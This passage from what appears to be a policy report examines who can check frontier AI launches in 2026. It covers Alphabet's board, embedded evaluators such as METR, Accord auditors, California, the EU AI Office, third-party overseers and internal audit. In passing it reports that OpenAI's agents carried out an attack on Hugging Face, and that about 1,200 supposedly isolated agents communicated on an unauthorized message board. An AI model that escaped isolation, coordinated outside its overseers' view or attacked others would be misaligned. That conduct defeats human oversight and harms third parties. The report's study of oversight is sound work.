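Alphabet's directors have a board's ordinary power to overrule or replace the chief executive, and Google's published safety framework gives them no additional power. Alphabet has no public benefit purpose and no separate trust. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board and together held a majority of shareholder votes at the end of 2024, according to its annual report for that year. If both wanted to stop a Gemini launch, they would very likely succeed, though there is no public sign that they have ever tried.

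Some directors hear about safety through the AGI Futures Council, but mostly about long-term questions. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

Alphabet's size could make its board more willing to act than the others. A three-month delay to a model would hurt Alphabet but wouldn't threaten its survival, because it also earns money from search, YouTube and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their next model. But Alphabet's directors also have many other things to discuss, so they may have less time for a dispute inside one division.

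### Evaluators and auditors

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's four groups of embedded assessors, which include METR and Apollo Research, also publish independently, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

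These assessors can learn what executives know without waiting for a briefing. METR has also published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, a company it works with. In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits their access much better than their power. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop, while METR's staff can write a report but have no such authority behind them. If they finished a report three days before a launch, executives might change their plans to avoid bad publicity, or they might launch and answer the criticism afterwards. The company can also decline to renew the arrangement, which gives evaluators who want to continue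 the work a reason to be tactful.

As described so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't give outside auditors the power to delay a launch. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against.

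### Governments

California can penalise a company after it breaks the state's AI law, SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called this "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since the law mainly requires a company to follow a safety plan it wrote itself (Fortune (2026)). The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the law.

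SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company that breaks the law repeatedly could owe much more, and a public finding that it broke the law might hurt it more than the fine. But the fine alone would hardly deter an executive who expected a launch to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

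On 16 November the state went further and sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result. The suit is good evidence that a government will confront a leading AI company. It could also reveal internal warnings, as Musk's lawsuit did. But the state filed it about four months after the attack, and the executives who made the decisions may have left their jobs before a court rules.

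The European Union's AI Office has the broadest formal powers of any government body with a role in these disputes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue held at its third-quarter pace for a year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, which is large enough to matter in a dispute over a safeguard.

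However, the Office doesn't license models. Companies must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will need enough computing power to count as a systemic risk. Under the code of practice, they also send it a report on the model's risks by the time they launch. The Office therefore hears about a new model early but may see the detailed evidence only on launch day. A restriction would apply only in the EU, so a company could launch in the United States while it contested the decision. No public case has yet shown whether the Office would withdraw a popular model.

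In the clearest example of a government slowing a launch beforehand, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so without a formal order. Companies have reason to comply with White House requests because the government can create problems for them in many other ways. But safety staff can't rely on such requests, because the administration decides when to make them and might just as easily press for a faster launch. The Senate draft would replace them with a legal power to block unsafe models.

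| Body | Strongest power | Information | What might hold it back | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Halts a launch | Briefings by leadership; contact with safety staff; the chair's observer rights | The Foundation's stake; memories of 2023 | The chair declines to say |
| Anthropic's board | Overrules the chief executive | Risk Reports; noncompliance reports | Shareholders' interests; the founders' influence | No known override |
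| Anthropic's LTBT | Refuses some Risk Reports; replaces directors | Risk Reports and other advice | The founders and employees could overrule it | Has appointed directors |
| Alphabet's board | Overrules the chief executive | Mainly management | Little time for one division's dispute | No known override |
| Embedded evaluators | Publish | Direct access, within limits | They need the company to renew their access | METR's critical report on OpenAI |
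| Accord auditors | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | The company hires them | None; due by 31 December |
| California | Penalises and sues | Company disclosures; whistleblowers; court documents | Slow courts; low penalties | The November suit against OpenAI |
| EU AI Office | Restricts or withdraws a model in the EU; fines | Company reports; its own evaluations | Public demand for the model | No known restriction |

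### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite worried about who would watch the regulator. Inspectors and firms learn to cooperate through repeated contact, but that contact also gives the firm time to win the inspector over. Economists and political scientists call this capture. A captured inspector still visits the factory and writes reports, but no longer makes demands that the firm would seriously resist.

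Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a third party, such as a trade union or consumer group. It would have access to all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and be able to take the firm to court under the same law as the regulator. A firm would then have to win over two overseers with different loyalties. They wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a group that became too comfortable with the firm could be replaced.

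The third party needs all of these at once. If it has only information, it can complain about a bad deal but can't change it. If it has a seat but no access to the evidence, it has to believe what the others tell it, and if it can only sue, it can't act until the deal is done. In the Australian state of Victoria, health and safety representatives elected by workers have nearly all of these powers. They can inspect a workplace, consult with the employer about a hazard, and direct that work stop if the threat is immediate.

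Nobody outside the AI companies has an equivalent position. METR has access but no vote, and its only sanction is to publish. California can sue, but it is not present when OpenAI's chief executive rejects a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest on paper, because it has observer rights, meets with safety staff and can halt a release. However, its members are not an independent third party, because they are directors of the organisation that owns a quarter of the company.

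One remedy would be to connect existing bodies by requiring METR's staff to send any serious warning to the board and the attorney general before a launch. The people with power would then hear from the people with the best information in time to act. This would resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's rule that a compliance director must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance group, except that the warning would come from someone management doesn't employ.

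There are good arguments against giving a third party this much power. An evaluator with a veto might stop a launch over weak evidence because nobody blames evaluators for products that never appear. Competitors or foreign spies might steal secrets more easily from a small non-profit than from a large company. Executives might also stop talking freely to METR's staff if anything they said could be passed to a prosecutor, and embedded evaluators would then lose some of the access that makes them useful. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the third party to negotiate with the firm as well as sue it, partly because they worried that it could be overzealous. Letting it hold a launch for ten days while the board reviews the evidence would carry less of this risk than giving it a permanent veto.

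### Internal audit and oversight boards

A company can also try to keep its directors better informed. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. He uses a standard model of risk management with three lines. The first is the people who build and sell the product. The second, which roughly corresponds to most safety staff, gives them expert help and challenges their decisions. The third, internal audit, checks whether the first two are doing their jobs.

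An internal auditor at OpenAI might compare the last ten launches with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and report to the board that leadership had rejected four without giving written reasons. The auditor wouldn't decide whether a model was safe, but would show the directors a pattern that a tester who saw only one rejection would miss. Schuett adds that the auditors could receive whistleblowers' complaints, which would give staff a route to the board that bypassed the executives.

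Most publicly traded companies already use the three-line model, so AI companies wouldn't have to invent a new structure. The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic and Alphabet trade, does not. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, depends on individual auditors' ability to spot bad practices, and can be captured by senior management. Auditors also tend to follow a yearly plan, which suits looking for patterns much better than resolving a dispute about an imminent launch.

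Under Ayres and Braithwaite's test, an internal auditor has the information and access to the decision-makers, but no power to impose sanctions. Suppose that, in the worked example at the start of the report, an auditor raises the chance that the board hears of a dispute to 0.6. If the board would then act with probability 0.4, the chance of an override is 0.24, which is enough for the leadership to add the safeguard. If the board would act with probability 0.05, the chance of an override is only 0.03, and the auditor's work changes nothing before the launch.

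An oversight board of outsiders would have the opposite problem, because it might have the power to decide but still decide badly if the company chose what it saw. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has promised to comply. But in October 2021 the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. A wrong decision about a post is also easy to correct, whereas an AI company would be giving outsiders power over its main source of revenue.

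Google's attempt at an outside council had even less effect. In March 2019 it announced a panel of experts to advise on its AI. Employees protested against one of the members, and Google dissolved the panel within ten days of announcing it. The council had no power to stop anything, so ending it did Google little harm beyond embarrassment. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, wrote before Anthropic's listing that the company's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). The experience of Meta and Google suggests that such machinery must include legal rights to information as well as votes.

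### Does an unused power deter anyone?

The best argument that these bodies already restrain executives is that an effective power to overrule them rarely has to be used. An executive who expects the SSC to object will add the safeguard first, and the public will see an ordinary launch. The SSC's power is also much easier to use than the one OpenAI's board used in 2023 to dismiss a popular chief executive, because the committee can ask for a particular safeguard without removing anyone. Two attorneys general back the committee, and since September it has had a member who openly says that the industry is failing to control the risk. OpenAI's decisions to slow Astra and shelve its successor are what one would expect if executives took such a committee seriously.

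Sceptics can explain the same silence differently. The members may never have halted a launch because they would never risk it, and the executives may know this. Most people who could overrule a chief executive owe their position to the company or to people close to it, and hear about its models mainly from the executives. They also remember that most of the directors who acted against OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 lost their seats within days. On this view, OpenAI slowed down in 2026 because its agents had attacked another company, and it would have slowed down even without a committee. Calvin told O'Brien that the 2025 commitments could be "a really big deal" or just "the words on paper".

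A record without any overrides would be some evidence for the sceptics' view, but how much depends on how well executives can predict what the committee will accept. Suppose they bring 20 launches to a committee that is willing to act, with a 5 percent chance each time of misjudging what it will accept. The chance that it never has to halt a launch is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, compared with 100 percent for a committee that would never act. Someone who started out thinking that both kinds of committee were equally likely should, after 20 launches without a halt, put the chance that the committee is willing to act at about 26 percent (0.36 / 1.36). If executives misjudge it only 1 percent of the time, the figure is about 45 percent, which is close to the 50 percent that person started with.

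Outsiders can't even make this calculation for OpenAI, because Kolter won't say whether the committee has ever intervened in a launch. Confidentiality helps the committee in some ways, since executives can give way without losing face and competitors don't learn what was wrong with the model. But it also makes it easier for the committee to back down, because nobody is embarrassed when a chief executive ignores a private objection, and the committee breaks no public promise by letting the launch proceed.
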